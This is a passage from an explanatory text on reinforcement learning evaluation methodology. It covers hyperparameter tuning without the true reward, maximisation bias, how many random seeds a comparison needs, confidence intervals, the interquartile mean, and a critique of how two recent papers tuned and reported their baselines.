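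So tuning without a reward is often possible, but the usual practice of tuning on the true return still overstates how well the algorithms perform. On the hand tasks, all three did much better with configurations chosen by the true return than with those chosen by a substitute. Behavioural cloning scored far above the expert on the pen task, which Hussenot and colleagues call an artefact of the selection, since an algorithm that copies the expert has no reason to surpass it.

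A ranking based on the true return could therefore be wrong for real users if one method's good configurations are easier to recognise without knowing that return. Researchers can check this by using state divergence to choose configurations and the true return only for the final scores. State divergence might favour PWIL, though, because PWIL minimises an upper bound on a Wasserstein distance of its own.

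State divergence also requires running the agent, which is slow and sometimes dangerous on a real robot. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) ranks policies using only recordings of successful attempts. At each recorded step, the policy's action scores 1 if it differs from the recorded action no more than successful attempts differ from each other in similar situations, and less than 1 otherwise. The method multiplies together the scores up to each step, and the final score is the average of these products. In a ten-step recording where every other action scores 1, a single score of 0.1 gives a final score of 0.28 if it occurs at step 3 and 0.82 if it occurs at step 9. An ordinary average would give 0.91 in both cases, although an early mistake spoils more of the attempt.

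They tested it on eight simulated two-armed tasks, with 12 saved versions of the policy from each training run. These are the results with held-out demonstrations:

| Criterion | Rank correlation with actual success | Best version ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| RACE | 0.83 | 44% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 31% |
| Action error | −0.22 | 0% |

In 900 trials of a diffusion policy on a real robot arm, validation loss and action error both ranked the policy's versions in roughly the reverse of their true order. Both measures ranked versions of a large pretrained model more accurately, but still less accurately than RACE did.

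This is good evidence against choosing by validation loss alone. It is only indirect evidence about tuning, because each ranking compared checkpoints from a single training run, and different configurations may fail in more varied ways. RACE also has its own settings. Its average correlation across tasks and sources of recordings was 0.80 with settings chosen for each task and 0.69 with shared settings. A user without any success rates would have to use the shared settings.

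### When the simulator stands for the real world

The right result to report also depends on what the simulator is for. *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (Vandergrift, Elelimy and White, 2026) separates two purposes. An engineer may want the best controller for a simulated water-treatment plant, and then any method of finding it is allowed. Other researchers use a simulator as a proxy for an agent that will learn on a single real plant, where every mistake has real consequences.

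For the engineer, the right things to report are the best configuration found and the best policy saved during training, even if performance later collapsed. Ordinary tuning doesn't suit the second purpose, because it resets the world for each configuration and discards the results of the failed ones, whereas in a real plant the consequences of those failures would remain. Vandergrift and colleagues suggest that researchers with this purpose report the reward collected during learning, including exploration, instead of pausing to test a frozen policy.

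Discarding the search runs can change a comparison considerably, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a method tries 20 configurations for a million steps each, with an average score of 0.3, and then runs the best one, which scores 0.9. A rival needs no tuning and always scores 0.6. After 10 million steps with the best configuration, the tuned method's lifetime average is (20 × 0.3 + 10 × 0.9)/30 = 0.5, still below the rival's. It draws level after 20 million such steps and leads from then on. A paper that discarded the search would report 0.9 against 0.6. The lifetime average is related to the penalty for tuning that Tang and Zhang propose, but it counts the reward lost during the search, so a search among safe configurations lowers it only slightly.

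Vandergrift and colleagues accept unlimited tuning in an accurate simulator when people train a policy there and then install it on a real machine, because the failures happen only in software. If the agent must keep learning on the machine, however, the configuration that was best in the simulator may not be best there. In that case, the score with one configuration shared across tasks is a better guide than the best score on each task, especially if the researcher chose that configuration on other tasks.

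## Deciding how many random seeds to run

Any reported score is partly luck, because a different seed would have given a different score. Researchers use tuning seeds to choose a configuration and test seeds to measure how well it performs. If they use the same runs for both, they will usually overestimate how well every method performs, and may overestimate some methods more than others.

### Why the winner of a search looks too good

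Let s be the standard deviation of one configuration's score across seeds. Its average over n seeds then varies around the true average with a standard deviation of s/√n. Suppose a search covers k configurations that are all equally good. Their averages still differ by chance, and the search picks the highest. If the averages are roughly bell-shaped, the winner's average exceeds the truth by about

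mₖ × s/√n

where mₖ is the expected maximum of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

| Equally good configurations | 1 seed each | 3 seeds | 10 seeds | 30 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54s | 0.89s | 0.49s | 0.28s |
| 100 | 2.51s | 1.45s | 0.79s | 0.46s |
| 1,000 | 3.24s | 1.87s | 1.03s | 0.59s |

Patterson and colleagues call this maximisation bias. They point out that someone can keep raising a method's reported score just by trying more configurations. If the method is a baseline, its inflated score may lead a researcher to drop a useful new idea.

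The bias from picking the highest-scoring configuration favors the method that gets more configurations. Suppose two identical methods are run with three seeds per configuration, and scores have standard deviation s across seeds. If one method gets 100 equally good configurations and the other gets 10, the first will appear to lead by 1.45s − 0.89s, or 0.56s, on average. Giving both methods the same number of configurations may not cancel the bias, because a method whose scores vary twice as much across seeds gets twice the boost.

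Real configurations differ in quality. If one is far better than the rest, it wins because it is better, and the bias almost disappears. The table is most accurate for the top configurations in a search, whose scores are close together.

Reporting the best score from each training run has a similar effect. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) examined published scores for CURL, an Atari algorithm whose developers had used a protocol similar to reporting the highest score reached during training. When they scored an older algorithm, DER, the same way, it scored far above CURL's published result. They also found strong support for DER being better under the usual protocol, which takes the score at the end of training.

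Picking the best seeds is worse than just running few, because it inflates the average score. Patterson and colleagues tried to reproduce a well-known five-run result for SAC on HalfCheetah. With 30 runs, they got a lower average and a wider spread than the original paper reported. Adding a phase of random exploration, which was in the code but not mentioned in the paper, brought the average close to the published one. The spread matched more closely only when they kept the best five of the 30 seeds. If scores are normally distributed, keeping the best five of 30 raises the average by about 1.45 standard deviations. The closer match doesn't show that the seeds in the original paper were selected, since five unselected seeds can also happen to give similar scores.

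### Fresh seeds for the final score

The remedy is to choose the configuration, then retrain it on seeds that weren't used to choose it. The new runs don't share the luck that made the configuration win, so on average they give its true score, however many configurations the search covered.

Patterson and colleagues consider this two-stage approach a reasonable starting point, with two reservations. The chosen configuration may not be the best one, so its score tends to understate what the method could reach. A narrow confidence interval around that score also reflects only the uncertainty about how that configuration performs, not the chance that another search would have chosen a different one.

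Repeating the whole search many times would show that second kind of uncertainty, but few people have enough compute. Patterson and colleagues suggest imitating it by resampling. For each configuration, you draw n times with replacement from its n runs and average the results. You then record the highest average across configurations, and repeat the process many times. As described, this shows how much the tuned score varies but makes the bias worse, because resampling adds noise to every average. With 100 equally good configurations and ten seeds, the recorded maximum would exceed the true value by about 1.1s, compared with 0.8s without resampling. It would be safer to score each winner on the runs its resample left out, which are about a third of them.

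### What happened when researchers tuned on more seeds

Eimer and colleagues measured the gap between tuning and test scores. They tuned PPO on Acrobot and SAC on Pendulum, judging each configuration by its average score over 1, 3, 5 or 10 tuning seeds, and then tested the best configuration on ten new seeds. These are the results for two of their search tools, given as negative returns, so lower is better.

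| Task and tuning seeds | DEHB, tuning | DEHB, test | Random search, tuning | Random search, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, 1 | 71 | 341 | 78 | 137 |
| Acrobot, 3 | 76 | 381 | 88 | 99 |
| Acrobot, 5 | 79 | 465 | 89 | 117 |
| Acrobot, 10 | 156 | 465 | 108 | 100 |
| Pendulum, 1 | 112 | 151 | 89 | 168 |
| Pendulum, 3 | 125 | 145 | 151 | 159 |
| Pendulum, 5 | 127 | 350 | 135 | 398 |
| Pendulum, 10 | 742 | 319 | 145 | 150 |

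Scores on tuning seeds shouldn't be compared with scores on test seeds. On Acrobot, random search with one tuning seed scored 78 on that seed and 137 on the test seeds (lower is better). A researcher who reported 78 for their own method and 137 for the baseline would appear to show a large improvement even if the two methods were the same. Eimer and colleagues warn against this comparison and note that researchers rarely report which seeds they used for tuning.

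Random search did better on both tasks with three tuning seeds than with one. Beyond three, test scores often got worse. Eimer and colleagues think averaging over more seeds makes the search problem harder. They may be right, but the evidence is weak because each result averages only five searches and the standard deviations are large. For random search on Pendulum with five tuning seeds, the standard deviation was 486 around an average of 398, so one or two failed searches could account for the bad result.

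The DEHB results on Acrobot are harder to explain. An Acrobot score is the number of steps the episode takes, up to a limit of 500, so lower is better. A test average of 465 means that at most about a tenth of the test runs can have scored below 150. Yet five tuning seeds averaged 79, which requires practically all of them to be below 150. The chance of that is about 1 in 100,000 per configuration, so picking the luckiest of even a few hundred configurations wouldn't produce it. Something else probably differed between tuning and testing, possibly training length, since DEHB trains many configurations only briefly. Whatever the cause, reporting the tuning score would have badly overstated performance.

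### How many test seeds two methods need

Suppose both methods have the same standard deviation s across seeds, and each runs on n test seeds. The difference between their averages has a standard error of s√(2/n). A researcher who accepts a 5% chance of claiming a difference where none exists will claim one when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of reaching that threshold (80% power), the true gap Δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting Δ = 2.8 × s√(2/n) and solving for n gives

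n ≈ 2 × 2.8² × (s/Δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (s/Δ)²

| True difference | Seeds per method |
|---|---|
| 2s | 4 |
| s | 16 |
| s/2 | 63 |
| s/4 | 251 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of seeds needed. When that number is very small, the formula gives slightly too few seeds, because the researcher also has to estimate s. An exact calculation gives 17 seeds for a difference of one standard deviation. If the methods have different spreads, the sum of the two variances replaces 2s².

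*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a handbook on reinforcement learning for language models, applies the formula to runs whose scores had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per method, detecting 3 points takes 44, and detecting 2 points takes almost 100. Verma warns that s must be the spread between independent training runs, not the spread between checkpoints of one run or the sampling error of the test set.

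With the usual three or five seeds, most real differences go undetected. If one method is better by a full standard deviation, running five seeds per method gives only about a 29% chance of a significant result. If it is better by half a standard deviation, the worse method will have the higher average 27% of the time with three seeds, so the ranking can flip even when hyperparameters don't interact.

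Reducing s can be more efficient than adding seeds. When a score averages only a few test episodes, part of s comes from random variation between those episodes, and testing an agent on more episodes usually takes less compute than training another agent. Verma also found that one low-precision training setup had a third of the usual standard deviation, which cut the required seeds from 56 to about 7. A comparison run this way supports conclusions only about that setup.

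In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two versions of DDPG on HalfCheetah, one that adds noise to the actions and one that adds it to the network's weights. A pilot with five seeds per version gave averages of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. Welch's t-test, which allows the two spreads to differ, found no significant difference (p = 0.1). They calculated that a one-sided test would have a 51% chance of missing a gap that large with five seeds per version, and a 19% chance with ten. When they ran ten, the difference was significant (p = 0.0037).

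But a small pilot often underestimates s. In the paper's simulations, an estimate from five seeds was 6% too low on average and could easily be 40% too low. With an estimate 40% too low, someone planning to detect a difference of 0.9s would run 7 seeds instead of 17. The paper recommends at least 20 seeds for the pilot and more test seeds than the formula gives. Twenty pilot seeds may take more compute than the comparison itself, so it is often better to take s from earlier runs of similar methods and round up.

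### Confidence intervals and what they can miss

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true average in 95% of repeated experiments. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the interval is the sample average plus or minus t × s/√n, where n is the number of seeds, s is the sample standard deviation of the scores, and t is a multiplier that depends on n. Patterson and colleagues give t as 4.30 for three seeds and 2.26 for ten, so the interval extends about 2.5s each way with three seeds and 0.7s with ten.

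The bootstrap makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. It draws n scores with replacement from the n observed, averages them, repeats this perhaps 10,000 times, and takes the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of those averages. With three seeds, this interval is too narrow. About 3.7% of resamples (1 in 27) contain only the lowest score, so the 2.5th percentile is the lowest score and, likewise, the 97.5th is the highest. For a symmetric distribution, the true average lies outside that range a quarter of the time.

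Colas and colleagues used 42 runs of one algorithm to measure how often statistical tests give false positives. They repeatedly drew two groups of runs at random and tested for a difference. With small groups, the bootstrap gave a false positive about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%, while Welch's test was only slightly above 5%. They had already found a significant difference (p = 0.031) between two sets of five runs of the same DDPG code with the same settings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) had reported a similar false positive a year earlier with TRPO, a forerunner of PPO.

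Colas and colleagues prefer Welch's test and would not use the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs. Patterson and colleagues default to the bootstrap because scores in reinforcement learning are often skewed, but they expect to need more runs. In practice, the two recommendations are similar. With fewer than 20 seeds, the t-interval is the better choice, and it helps to look at the individual scores as well. With more than 20, the bootstrap is safer.

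Neither method can account for a kind of run that is missing from the sample. On a small navigation task called Puddle World, about 5% of Patterson and colleagues' DQN agents failed badly. Ten seeds have a 60% chance of including no failures, in which case the researcher overestimates the average performance and underestimates the spread. Here, about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals, and 30 for an accurate average.

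A comparison of two methods should use a confidence interval for the difference between their averages. Many readers instead check whether the two methods' separate intervals overlap, which is too strict. If each average has a standard error of e, the separate 95% intervals overlap until the averages are 3.9e apart, but a gap of 2.8e is already significant at the 5% level.

Checking many differences makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends correcting for the number of comparisons. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted false positive rate by that number. With five comparisons, a 5% rate becomes a 1% threshold for each, and detecting a difference of one standard deviation then takes 24 seeds per method instead of 16.

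### Intervals over many tasks, and the interquartile mean

A benchmark with many tasks provides more data for comparing two methods. With two seeds on each of eight similarly noisy tasks, you can measure the average gap between the methods about as precisely as you could measure the gap on a single task with 16 seeds. This precision applies only to the average over those eight tasks.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend a stratified bootstrap for such averages, which resamples runs separately within each task so that every resample keeps the same mix of tasks. They checked the confidence intervals on 26 Atari games against 200 runs of one algorithm, DER. The intervals were reliable with about ten or more runs per game but too narrow with three.

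The number of runs needed also depends on the summary statistic. Papers on that benchmark mostly reported the median over games, using three to five runs, but Agarwal and colleagues found that the median needed 50 to 100. When they compared an algorithm with a copy whose scores they had artificially raised, the median needed 25 runs to detect a 25% improvement and 100 runs to detect a 10% improvement. The median ignores most of the data because it depends only on the one or two games in the middle.

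"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean (IQM), which is the mean of the middle half of the scores pooled from all runs and tasks. Unlike an ordinary mean, it can't be dominated by one game with an enormous score, and it needs far fewer runs than the median. The paper also suggests reporting the optimality gap, which is the average shortfall below a target score, and the probability of improvement, which is the chance that a run of one method beats a run of the other on a randomly chosen task. The developers of UCB-DrAC had claimed that it improved on an algorithm called PLR, but its probability of improvement over PLR was only 40–50%.

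The IQM can hide failures. Suppose method A always scores 0.85, while method B scores 0.95 on 80% of its seeds and 0 on the rest. B's mean is only 0.76, but its IQM is 0.95 because the IQM leaves out the lowest quarter of scores, which includes all the failures. Patterson and colleagues saw DQN agents that flew off into space in Lunar Lander or learned to jump off the cliff in Cliff World, and they object to dropping such runs as outliers. They consider the IQM most useful across a collection of tasks, some trivial and some nearly impossible. Even there, a method's IQM may not drop when it fails completely on one task out of four, so the scores for each task should still be reported alongside the IQM.

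### When pairing runs by seed helps

Two methods that start from the same initial conditions share some of the random variation in their scores. If their scores on matching seeds have correlation ρ, the variance of the difference falls from 2s² to 2s²(1 − ρ), and the required number of seeds falls by the same factor. With ρ = 0.5, eight matched pairs are as precise as 16 independent runs of each method, apart from the small-sample correction.

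Giving two agents the same seed doesn't guarantee that their runs will be correlated. In an example from Patterson and colleagues, two agents have networks of different sizes, so initialising them draws different quantities of random numbers. The agents then get different starting positions in Puddle World. Using separate seeds for the agent and the environment fixes this.

Pairing probably helps most when much of the luck comes from the environment, such as an easy or difficult starting position. In long training runs, the two agents soon act differently and gather different experience, so ρ may be near zero. A researcher can estimate ρ from the first few pairs. If it is near zero, pairing does little harm, but the researcher still needs the full number of seeds.

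### A finding from three seeds that ten did not support

Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, trains agents on judgements of which of two outcomes is better, without numerical rewards. An early sweep with three seeds suggested that this method was less sensitive to its hyperparameters than the alternatives. Yu then wrote down the test and the decision rule in advance and ran nine combinations of learning rate and number of update passes, with ten seeds each. The measure was the share of the best setting's improvement over a starting score that the worst setting retained:

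| | Learning from comparisons | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| Acrobot | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.92 |

The new method was much less sensitive than PPO on Lunar Lander but more sensitive on Acrobot. It didn't differ clearly from GRPO on either task, and Yu withdrew the claim.

Measuring sensitivity as the gap between the best and worst of nine hyperparameter settings is especially unreliable with few seeds, because it uses the highest and lowest of nine noisy averages. If all nine settings were equally good, the best and worst averages would still differ by about 1.7s with three seeds per setting and 0.9s with ten, where s is the standard deviation across seeds. A method with noisy runs therefore looks sensitive even when its hyperparameters make no difference.

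Ten seeds were also too few for some questions. Yu also tested whether learning from comparisons performed as well as GRPO, to within 10% of GRPO's improvement over a random policy. The test confirmed this on one of four tasks and was inconclusive on the other three. On Hopper, the averages were 1,881 and 1,914, but each had a margin of error of more than 400. If the two methods are equal on that task, showing it to within 10% would take roughly 160 seeds per method. A non-significant difference from a small study is weak evidence that two methods perform the same.

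### Dividing runs between configurations and seeds

A search with a fixed number of runs can try many configurations once or a few configurations several times. Which is better depends on how much the configurations really differ. Suppose their true averages follow a bell curve with standard deviation c. The configuration that wins a search of k configurations with n seeds each is then better than the average configuration by

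c × mₖ / √(1 + s²/(n·c²))

in expectation. These are the values for 100 runs, in units of c:

| Division of 100 runs | c = 3s | c = s | c = s/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 configurations, 1 seed | 2.38 | 1.77 | 0.79 |
| 50 configurations, 2 seeds | 2.19 | 1.84 | 0.96 |
| 20 configurations, 5 seeds | 1.85 | 1.70 | 1.12 |
| 10 configurations, 10 seeds | 1.53 | 1.47 | 1.12 |

One seed per configuration is best when configurations differ a lot, but five or ten are better when they differ by less than the noise between seeds.

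As a search narrows to good configurations, the differences between them usually shrink to about the size of seed noise. In 92% of the searches that Omi and colleagues studied, scores varied more across configurations than across seeds, but the two were about equal among the best quarter of configurations. The 92% probably overstates the contrast a little, because each trial was a single run and the spread across configurations therefore includes seed noise. Eimer and colleagues also saw the largest seed variation in configurations of middling quality, so measuring seed noise only on good configurations may underestimate it for the whole sweep. Even with these caveats, the pattern is clear enough to use when deciding how many seeds to run.

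Early in a search, runs should go to new configurations, with one or two seeds each. Once several good configurations have emerged, more tuning seeds help to separate them. The winner should then be tested on fresh seeds, enough to detect the smallest difference that matters. With 200 runs per method, a researcher might try 100 configurations once, run the best ten on five more seeds each, and keep the last 50 runs for testing. With 50 test seeds per method, the researcher can detect a difference of about 0.56 standard deviations. If only a difference of one standard deviation matters, 16 or 17 test seeds are enough, and the other 33 runs can go back into the search.

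It would be a mistake to use all the search runs for test seeds instead. More seeds give a more precise estimate of the gap at the chosen settings, but they don't improve those settings. In the invented example of a regulariser at two learning rates, the regulariser leads by 0.30 at the high rate but trails by 0.05 when each method uses its best rate. A thousand seeds at the high rate would produce a very narrow interval around 0.30, and a reader who plans to tune would be very confident that the regulariser helps when it actually does slightly worse after tuning.

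The attempt to reproduce the SAC result shows the same thing with real agents. It compared SAC with DDPG, and DDPG looked weak even with 30 seeds, because most of its settings were a code library's defaults or copied from SAC. When Patterson and colleagues switched to published settings tuned for DDPG, again with 30 seeds, DDPG improved greatly. Without the initial phase of random exploration, it was competitive with SAC and probably better.

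## Planning a comparison and checking a published one

A researcher with a fixed number of runs has to divide them between finding good settings and measuring them. Eimer and colleagues recommend seven steps:

1. Separate the tuning conditions from the test conditions. This covers variations of the environment and the seeds for the environment, the starting states, the agent and the search tool.
2. List every hyperparameter that is likely to affect training, with its range.
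3. Choose a search method.
4. Set its budget.
5. Choose the score to optimise, averaged over enough episodes to be reliable.
6. Run the search under the tuning conditions with several tuning seeds.
7. Test the resulting configurations under the test conditions with separate seeds, and report those results.

Every method, including the baselines, should go through the same steps with the same budget, search space and test seeds. A researcher who reuses published settings should state where they came from and how they were tuned. If that information is missing, Eimer and colleagues prefer retuning. They advise using at least five tuning seeds but give few other numbers, because the right ones depend on the task.

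### A plan with 3,000 runs

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of three discriminator regularisers (gradient penalty, spectral normalisation or dropout) works best after tuning on four simulated robots.

| Stage | Configurations per regulariser and task | Seeds for each | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search | 50 | 3 | 1,800 |
| 2. Finalists | 5 | 10 new | 600 |
| 3. Test | 1 | 50 new | 600 |

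Before the first run, the researcher writes down the question, the tasks, the search ranges, the training length, the score and three separate lists of seeds. The researcher also records the smallest difference that would matter to a user, such as 0.1 on the scale where the expert scores 1. Patterson and colleagues advise stating the expected result too, because someone who keeps changing the performance measure or the environment will eventually find one where their algorithm wins. The researcher keeps failed runs in the averages and doesn't replace them with runs on new seeds.

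In **stage one**, the researcher varies the discriminator's learning rate, observation normalisation and the regulariser's strength together, because they may interact. All three regularisers are tested on the same 50 random combinations of the shared hyperparameters. This shows the gap between the regularisers at each setting, and so whether their ranking depends on the learning rate. Spectral normalisation has no strength to tune in its basic form, but it still gets 50 configurations because Patterson and colleagues treat equal numbers of configurations as the minimum for fairness.

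Fifty random configurations have a 92% chance of including one of the best 5%. For each regulariser and task, the five with the highest averages become finalists. Two results would change the plan:

- If the best configurations cluster at the end of a range, the researcher extends that range for every regulariser and searches again. The extra runs have to come from somewhere, so it helps to decide in advance which task to drop.
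- If nearly every configuration on a task scores close to the expert, or close to a random policy, that task can't separate the regularisers. Dropping it saves 300 runs, enough for 33 more test seeds per regulariser on each of the other tasks.

In **stage two**, the researcher runs each finalist on ten new seeds and picks the one with the highest average score, ignoring the scores from stage one. It is normal for the finalists to score somewhat lower than they did in stage one. But if they score no better than an average configuration, three seeds were too few to find good ones, and the researcher should repeat the search with more seeds and fewer tasks.

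At this stage the researcher can also check whether the final test will be precise enough. With 50 test seeds and a correction for three pairs of regularisers, the average gap over the four tasks has to be about 0.32s for an 80% chance of detection, where s is again the standard deviation across seeds. Testing every pair on every task makes 12 comparisons, and each gap then has to be about 0.74s for the same chance. If s is 0.2, these gaps are 0.065 and 0.15, so the researcher can make claims about the average but will miss many differences of 0.1 on single tasks. If s is above 0.31, even the average is too imprecise to detect a difference of 0.1 reliably. Dropping the weakest regulariser then leaves 75 test seeds for each of the other two on every task, which is enough for s up to about 0.44.

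**Stage three** runs each winner on 50 new seeds. New seeds are necessary because, even if the five finalists were equally good, the one with the highest average would look about 0.37s too good. Nothing changes after this stage starts, including the number of seeds, because adding seeds until a difference becomes significant would raise the false positive rate. If the confidence interval for a gap includes both 0 and 0.1, the paper should report the result as undecided.

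*When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026), a study of expert-guided reinforcement learning, divides its runs differently, giving each method 30 trials with 20 seeds per trial and then running the best configuration on 100 new seeds (50 on one task, where memory was limited). Using that many seeds per trial helps mainly when the configurations perform almost equally well, but the study ran its seeds in parallel on a GPU, so extra seeds may have taken less time than extra trials.

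### The same question with 300 runs

Spreading 300 runs over three regularisers and four tasks leaves 25 runs for each combination. Trying ten configurations with one seed each would use ten of those runs. The other 15 would be test seeds, which could reliably detect only gaps of about one standard deviation or more.

A researcher short of compute should cut tasks first, because that narrows the conclusion, while cutting the search or the test seeds makes it unreliable. With one task, each regulariser gets 100 runs: 40 configurations with one seed each, the best four on five new seeds each, and the winner on 40 test seeds. This design can detect a gap of about 0.72s after correcting for three pairs. If the researcher needs to detect a smaller gap, they can drop one regulariser. They can also make the search easier by fixing some hyperparameters at published values, but they still have to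 search over the discriminator's learning rate and keep the equal budgets and fresh test seeds. Patterson and colleagues say that a lack of compute doesn't excuse an incomplete experiment, so the researcher should choose a question they can answer within the budget.

One task is not enough to claim that a regulariser is best for adversarial imitation learning in general. A full ranking of the three would also be doubtful if two of them are close, since Omi and colleagues found that rankings kept changing after the best scores had levelled off. Claims that a method is easy to tune need even more evidence, and Patterson and colleagues would want tests of many hyperparameter values over a wide range, possibly in several environments.

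Some claims can still be supported with little compute. To show that an agent *can* learn to walk without a regulariser, a researcher needs only one configuration that works on new seeds. Showing that it *can't* requires a thorough search for such a configuration. Patterson and colleagues make the same point about papers that claim to fix a baseline's failure, where showing that the fix works is much easier than showing that the baseline fails.

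*TANDEM* (2026), a paper on multi-agent reinforcement learning, uses even fewer training runs and limits its claims accordingly. It trains each method once, with the same seed, tests the resulting policies on 100 new episodes, and claims differences only for that seed. This is a reasonable way to compare trained policies, but it can't show which algorithm would usually produce the better policy.

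### What a paper needs to report

Eimer and colleagues provide a 17-item checklist, which also covers code, software versions and hardware. To judge a comparison, a reader mostly needs to know:

- which tasks the researchers used for tuning and which for the final scores, a distinction that *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* also asks papers to make explicit;
- which hyperparameters they varied for each method, over what ranges, and the final values;
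- the search method and each method's tuning budget;
- how they chose the configuration they report;
- the tuning seeds and the test seeds;
- the source of any reused settings;
- the results for each task, with the number of runs and the uncertainty.

Two recent papers differ greatly on the items in this list. *Convex-Concave Reinforcement Learning* (Deshmukh, Chittepu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CCRL, an algorithm that can give credit to several consecutive decisions in one update. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (Tran, Yao and Yu, 2025) introduces TEMPO, which trains language models to reason.

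| | Deshmukh and colleagues, main chain task | Tran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Methods with their own search | All | PPO; none documented for the others |
| Search ranges | Full grids | Final values only |
| Configurations | 1,296 for PPO, 3,456 for CCRL | Not given |
| Tuning seeds | 10, listed | Not given |
| Test runs | 300 new seeds | Number not given |
| Uncertainty | Standard errors | None |

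### A separate search for every method

The chain task has four to six stages. At each stage before the last, the agent can leave for a reward of 1 or continue for a reward of −5. At the last stage, one action gives a reward of 100 and the other gives −80. In the four-stage chain, continuing from the first stage and then acting at random returns −5.5 on average, so leaving looks better at first.

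Deshmukh and colleagues tried every configuration in each grid on 10 seeds and kept the 12 with the highest average return over training. They then ran these on 300 new seeds and reported the one with the best final return. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 1, the results were:

| Stages | PPO | CCRL, one decision at a time | CCRL, all decisions together |
|---|---|---|---|
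| 4 | 0.939 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 0.920 | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| 6 | 0.916 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

They chose the winner using the same 300 seeds that they report, so the scores are slightly too high, by at most about 0.024 for PPO on six stages. This favours PPO, whose results varied more.

The paper describes the tuning of the two methods as identical, and both had the same networks, the same choices for the exploration bonus and the same amount of data per training run. But CCRL had 2.7 times as many configurations as PPO. The values listed for CCRL multiply to 6,912 configurations, twice the stated number, so its tuning advantage may have been even larger. On a simpler two-step task, PPO had the larger search, with 900 configurations against 432, but CCRL still reached 90% of the best return sooner, after an average of 1.38 updates compared with 3.29. Extra tuning therefore probably doesn't explain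 all of CCRL's speed.

Ten tuning seeds may have been too few for PPO. Deshmukh and colleagues note that a run on the chain tends either to solve it or to learn to leave early. On that basis, about 9% of the PPO runs failed on six stages. A configuration with that failure rate has a 39% chance of succeeding on all ten tuning seeds, so it could easily have scored as well in the search as one that never fails. The 12 finalists may therefore not have included the most reliable PPO configuration.

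The results are good evidence that CCRL, as tuned here, solves these chains more reliably than PPO. They are weaker evidence for the paper's explanation that crediting several decisions together matters more as the chain gets longer. CCRL also beat PPO when it considered one decision at a time. Considering all decisions together clearly helped on the five-stage chain, where CCRL reached 90% of the best return after 1.2 updates instead of 5.7, but it made little difference on the four-stage and six-stage chains.

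The other experiments leave more questions unanswered. In a simulated sepsis treatment task, both methods ended with about 82% survival, but CCRL averaged 0.815 over training and PPO 0.732. Each did best at the smallest value tried for its clipping hyperparameter, so even smaller values could widen or narrow the gap. On four standard control tasks, Deshmukh and colleagues claim only that CCRL is competitive with PPO. They report test seeds 0–99 for these tasks but no grids or tuning seeds. If they tuned on the same ten seeds as they did for the chain, they also tested on those seeds.

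### One method's settings as the starting point for the rest

TEMPO builds on GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and gives every token in an answer the same credit. TEMPO arranges the answers in a tree that branches where they diverge. The value of a partial answer is the fraction of answers beginning with it that are correct, and each token gets extra credit for the change in value it causes. If three of six answers are correct, and all three are among the four answers on one branch, the token that starts that branch gets an extra 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 before scaling.

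Tran and colleagues tuned PPO on a model with 1.7 billion parameters to find settings that worked well on both mathematics and medical questions. They then used those settings to initialise GRPO, TEMPO and HEPO (a version of GRPO that updates only the most uncertain tokens). They justify this by saying that the update rules are similar, PPO's settings are a strong starting point, and sharing them allows a systematic comparison. They also gave every method 60 sampled answers per training question. The paper doesn't document any further tuning of the other three methods, and the table that should contain PPO's search ranges lists only single values.

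As documented, this design doesn't favour TEMPO over PPO, because the settings were chosen for PPO. The comparison with GRPO is harder to interpret. Both methods started from the same borrowed settings, so the comparison shows which is better near those settings, but not after tuning. A learning rate that suits PPO may suit TEMPO better than GRPO, or the reverse. The 4-billion-parameter model also used the smaller model's settings, although the best settings can change with model size, as the best weight decay did in the pretraining study by Kim and colleagues.

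The missing uncertainty estimates are a bigger problem. On MATH, a set of math problems, the smaller model scored 87.0% with TEMPO and 82.4% with GRPO, a lead of 4.6 points. But when Tran and colleagues varied the number of answers per question on the same model and benchmark, TEMPO led by only about 0.5 to 2 points. The main experiment used six answers, within the range they tested, so the number of answers doesn't explain the larger lead, but variation between runs might. If the standard deviation between runs were 5 points, as in Verma's examples, single runs of two identical methods would differ by at least 4.6 points about half the time.

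TEMPO's lead is probably not just luck, however. It came first on the benchmark it trained on in all four combinations of model and subject. If the four methods were equally good and each had one run per combination, the chance of this would be 1 in 256. This is reasonable evidence that TEMPO does better at these settings, but not that the gain is 4.6 points or that the lead would hold if GRPO had its own search. Training both methods on the smaller model at three learning rates, with five seeds per learning rate, would take 30 runs and test both points.
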